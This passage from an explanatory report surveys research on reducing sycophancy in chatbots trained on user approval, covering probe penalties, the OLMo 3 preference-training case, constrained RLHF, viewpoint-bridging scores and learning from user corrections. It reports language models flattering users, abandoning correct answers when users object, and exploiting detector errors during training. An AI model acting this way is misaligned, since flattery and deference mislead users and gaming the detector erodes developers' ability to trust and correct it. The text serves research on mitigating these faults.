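Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, which needs a reliable detector of agreement. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already built such a detector from a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations. They used the probe on a reward model's activations to score how sycophantic an answer was, then subtracted this score from the reward.

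Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty by asking a chatbot to comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. They used the reward to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Picking from more answers made the comments depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less with the penalty added. They left the trade-off with performance to later work and warned that probes can be brittle.

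Penalising individual answers may fail when no single answer looks sycophantic. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in OLMo 3, an open language model. One stage of its training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Most of the preferred answers came from a strong model and most of the rejected ones from a weak model. After this stage, OLMo 3 was much more likely to abandon its answer to a factual question when a user objected. Yet a language model judging the training pairs labelled fewer than 1% of them sycophantic.

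The likely explanation is that the strong model gives in to users far more often than the weak one, and that OLMo 3 picked up this difference from answers on unrelated subjects. Fel and colleagues found that filtering the data or penalising individual answers did little more than training the model less would have. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 60,000 suspect training examples did not reduce sycophancy.

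Fel and colleagues used a different penalty, which worked. They located a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy, then penalised the model whenever its preference for one answer over another depended on that direction. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model kept the improvements that DPO normally brings. The method worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

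These were not live ratings, which may cause sycophancy more directly. If users press thumbs-up on answers that openly flatter them, a detector can find those answers, and a simpler penalty could be enough. But flattery could also come with warmth or confidence, and then penalising individual answers may again miss it.

Training against a detector can make the detector less accurate. In the OLMo 3 experiment, the original probe's chance of scoring a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one fell from 98% to 93%. A newly fitted probe separated the two perfectly, so a developer would need to keep refitting the probe. Shapira and colleagues also warn that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement, and that training may exploit a detector's systematic errors.

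#### When agreement is right

A uniform penalty on agreement would punish a model for agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by penalizing only agreement with mistaken claims, but someone then has to decide which claims are mistaken. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to sort users' claims by validity could help, since it also judges whether a response should have challenged the claim. Its verdict matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The remaining errors matter more in training than in a test, because a model can learn which mistakes the grader misses.

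The right penalty may also change after release. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A developer that sets the penalty using anonymous prompts could therefore set it too low for a chatbot that remembers its users.

OpenAI's use of sycophancy scores in training GPT-5 is the best evidence that this kind of correction can work at scale, although GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in other ways.

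### A minimum for accuracy and helpfulness

A penalty targets one known fault. A constraint instead says what an answer must provide before approval counts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{user}}] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[a] \ge a_{\min}, \;\; \mathbb{E}[h] \ge h_{\min}$$

This design maximises predicted approval, $r_{\text{user}}$, while keeping measured accuracy, $a$, and measured helpfulness, $h$, at or above minimums the developer chooses. Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises, has the same form but sets an upper limit on harm instead of the two minimums.

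When a developer adds weighted scores, a high enough approval score can offset any loss of accuracy. This may have contributed to the fall in helpfulness in Meta's trial with hearts, which used fixed weights and a variant of the framework in *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024). Han and colleagues also used separate prompts for each reward, so the helpfulness reward model did not score the answers to the prompts used for hearts. A constraint of the kind described above would apply both measures to the same answers.

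The usual way to enforce a constraint is to turn it back into a weighted sum and adjust the weights during training. The model trains on $r_{\text{user}} + \lambda_a a + \lambda_h h$. The algorithm raises $\lambda_a$ when accuracy is below the minimum and lowers it when accuracy is above the minimum, though never below zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this procedure for several minimums at once. The developer can then set a minimum of 86% accuracy without guessing what weight will produce it.

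The flattery example shows how a constraint and a penalty differ. Flattering answers were right 70% of the time and plain ones 90%. Suppose a checker can always tell which answers are right, and $\beta = 0.05$.

| Training | Accuracy | Flattering share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 20% |
| Approval only | 77% | 65% |
| Approval, with average accuracy of at least 86% | 86% | 63% |
| Approval, choosing only among correct answers | 100% | 59% |
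| Approval, with a penalty of 0.10 for flattery | 86% | 20% |

A bonus of just 0.03 for each correct answer restores accuracy to 86%. But the model achieves this mainly by giving answers that are both correct and flattering, so flattery hardly falls. The bonus solves the problem if flattery is harmful only because it brings errors, but it doesn't help someone whose chatbot praises a cruel plan that is factually sound.

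The strictest version is to choose only among correct answers. With best-of-N sampling, the developer discards answers that fail the check and keeps the remaining one with the highest predicted approval. On hard questions, it is more likely that no answer will pass. If a model is wrong 70% of the time, four attempts have a 24% chance of all failing, and the developer then needs a fallback, such as having the model admit uncertainty.

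A minimum on the average score is easier to meet but can hide harm to a small group. If accuracy fell from 86% to 36% for 2% of users, overall accuracy would drop by only one point, and a slight improvement for everyone else would offset that. Some newer methods replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of scores. Training may also fail to enforce the requirement. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual method, which adjusts the weight on the penalty during training, doesn't guarantee that the model meets the limit. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the model exceeds the limit.

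#### Who measures accuracy

Users can't supply the accuracy score, because the constraint is there to correct for their inability to judge accuracy. For code, the developer can run tests, provided they are harder than the simple tests that misled evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues. For medicine or law, the developer can pay experts to grade a sample of answers and train a model on their grades. For most everyday questions, the developer would probably rely on another language model, preferably one with access to reference material. Williams and colleagues found that a language model judge could miss subtle manipulation.

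The measure of helpfulness has a similar weakness. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses the reward model's own helpfulness scores to set its minimum, at 70% of the way from the original policy's score to that of the highest-scoring choices. The paper states that this minimum is not "an externally calibrated welfare floor". If the reward model learned from annotators who liked flattery, a flattering answer will pass more easily.

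Instructions to an automated judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the emphasis than without it. The effect is modest, but a company might well ask for these qualities.

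*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) computes rewards without ratings or correct answers. The model answers the same true/false question many times while a user pushes a view, and each time it also predicts what share of all the answers will be "true". An answer's reward is higher if the answer is more common than the group predicted, and also if the prediction made with it was accurate. For example, if 60% of answers are "true" and the typical prediction was 50%, the first part of the reward is $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$ for "true" and $\log(0.4/0.5) = -0.22$ for "false".

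Training on this reward cut the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The training took considerably more computation than methods that use correct answers. Because the reward is based on the model's existing beliefs, it can make those beliefs more stable but can't show when they are wrong.

OpenAI's promise to block releases over behaviour problems applies the same idea to whole models. Blocking a release keeps a popular but faulty model from reaching users, but it doesn't change the reward used in training.

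### Approval from people who disagree

X faces a similar problem in Community Notes, its fact-checking programme. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A simple count of votes would favour notes that please the larger political side. The programme was once called Birdwatch, and *Understanding Birdwatch* gives the equation that it uses to predict how user $u$ will rate note $n$:

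$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The constant $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the user's leniency. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is large when the two match. The term $i_n$ is the note's appeal beyond what viewpoint and leniency explain, and X uses it as the note's score. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, attributing as much as possible to viewpoint before raising $i_n$.

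Suppose 80% of raters are on one side ($f_u = 1$) and 20% on the other ($f_u = -1$), with $\mu$ and $i_u$ set to zero. A partisan note pleases 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, while another note pleases 60% of each. The partisan note wins a simple vote, with 74% approval against 60%. The equation gives the partisan note $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0.4$, and the other $i_n = 0.6$ and $f_n = 0$, so the note with support from both sides scores higher.

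#### One reader per answer

Many people rate the same note, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. A single rating cannot separate $i_n$ from $f_n$, because a thumbs-up could mean either that the answer was good or that it matched the user's views.

A developer could get around this by training a reward model to predict both numbers, the general score and the viewpoint, from the text of the conversation and the answer. This would pool information across similar answers given to different people. The developer would then train the language model on the general score only. The developer would still need enough ratings from each user to place them on the scale, and most users give few or none.

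The larger problem is that flattery can win approval from every group, because a chatbot can take each user's side. If the approval rates in the running example are the same in both groups, viewpoint explains none of flattery's 0.1 advantage. The general score then keeps all of that advantage, and training amplifies flattery as much as before.

To remove the bias from users' own stakes in an answer, the developer would have to show the same answer to people with different stakes. For example, someone who has had trouble with a demanding flatmate could rate advice written for one. This requires paid or volunteer raters and users' permission to share private conversations, so it would suit a small sample better than everyday ratings. Rewarding approval across groups with different stakes is better suited to answers that many people might receive in nearly the same form, such as an explanation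 of a new tax law.

#### Evidence from Community Notes

The method is used at scale, where it has known weaknesses. *Gaming Consensus* used X's historical data to test whether coordinated raters could fake agreement between the two sides. With fewer than ten ratings, they could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. In some cases, rating a note as unhelpful could raise its score, because the rating changed the algorithm's estimate of who supported the note. X has since deployed countermeasures.

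*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the Community Notes algorithm also suppressed a substantial fraction of helpful notes. A chatbot trained this way might become bland on any subject where one side dislikes the facts. If both sides share a misconception, an answer that repeats it will get a high score.

### Correcting for who gives ratings

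Reweighting addresses a simpler fault, which is that the people who rate aren't typical of the product's users. If a certain kind of user is half as likely as others to rate, each of their ratings counts double. Polling firms do much the same when too few young people answer a survey.

This correction works only if the developer knows how likely each rating was. In an earlier example, plain and flattering answers both satisfied 80% of users, but users rated 3% of the flattering answers that satisfied them and 1% of all other answers. Out of 1,000 flattering answers, that gives 24 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down. Dividing each count by its rating rate recovers the true figures, 800 satisfied users and 200 dissatisfied ones. But a log of ratings doesn't contain those rates, because it doesn't record how the silent users felt. Weighting by age or country wouldn't help if satisfied users in every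 group are more likely to respond. The developer could estimate the rates by asking a random sample of users for a rating and ensuring that most reply.

Reweighting also does little to protect a small group of users who reward harmful answers. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model could recognise such users from the conversation. If no one else writes a certain kind of prompt, the model's training on that prompt depends entirely on their ratings. Halving the weight of each of those ratings still leaves the harmful answer rated above the alternatives.

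Companies can balance the mix of conversations as well as the mix of people. Nie and colleagues, who used user signals only to select training data, limited each AI character to 3% of the conversations and kept the mix of regions and languages close to a target. Before training the main reward model, they filtered out pairs of responses that differed in length or number of emoji, so that the model would be less likely to learn those differences instead of quality. Nie and colleagues used these steps in a live system but didn't report how much each one contributed.

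Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing preference data by whether the user's claim was valid and how open the user seemed to disagreement. Raters in their data preferred validation more strongly when the user seemed less open. If most users in the data happen to be right, a model could learn to agree with everyone, and balancing could prevent this. The OLMo 3 results are a reason for caution, since changing which examples a model is trained on may not remove a habit that all of them weakly reinforce.

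### Learning from corrections

A thumbs-down says that something was wrong, while a reply often says what. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose needs no separate reward model to use this information. It shows the model the user's next message and asks how likely each word of the original answer would have been if the model had known what the user was about to say. For the $i$-th token $y_i$ (a word or part of a word), the training signal is

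$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. If the signal is negative, training makes the token less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model says yes and then repeats the claim in a sentence. The user complains about the extra words. Reading the complaint makes those words less likely but not the "yes", so the model learns exactly which part to drop.

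Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 logged conversations between real users and older versions of ChatGPT. On AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of answers, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% and Qwen3-4B's from 37.9% to 46.1%. Both also followed instructions better. But Qwen3-4B's score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. The two OLMo 3 models improved only slightly.

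The method cannot use conversations in which the user left without replying, which excluded about 6,000 of the original 20,000. Many of those users may have been satisfied, so the data contains more complaints than praise.

Corrections can also be wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method optimises for what the user who replied wants. If a model correctly says that Canberra is Australia's capital and the user insists on Sydney, a model that tends to defer to users will assign "Canberra" a lower probability once the objection is in its context. Training would then teach it to say "Sydney" before anyone objects. The study's benchmarks don't include users who insist on a wrong answer, so good scores don't rule out this problem. A developer could check disputed facts before training and discard corrections that contradict a reliable source. Complaints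 about tone or format can't be checked this way, and the user's word may be the best evidence available for them.
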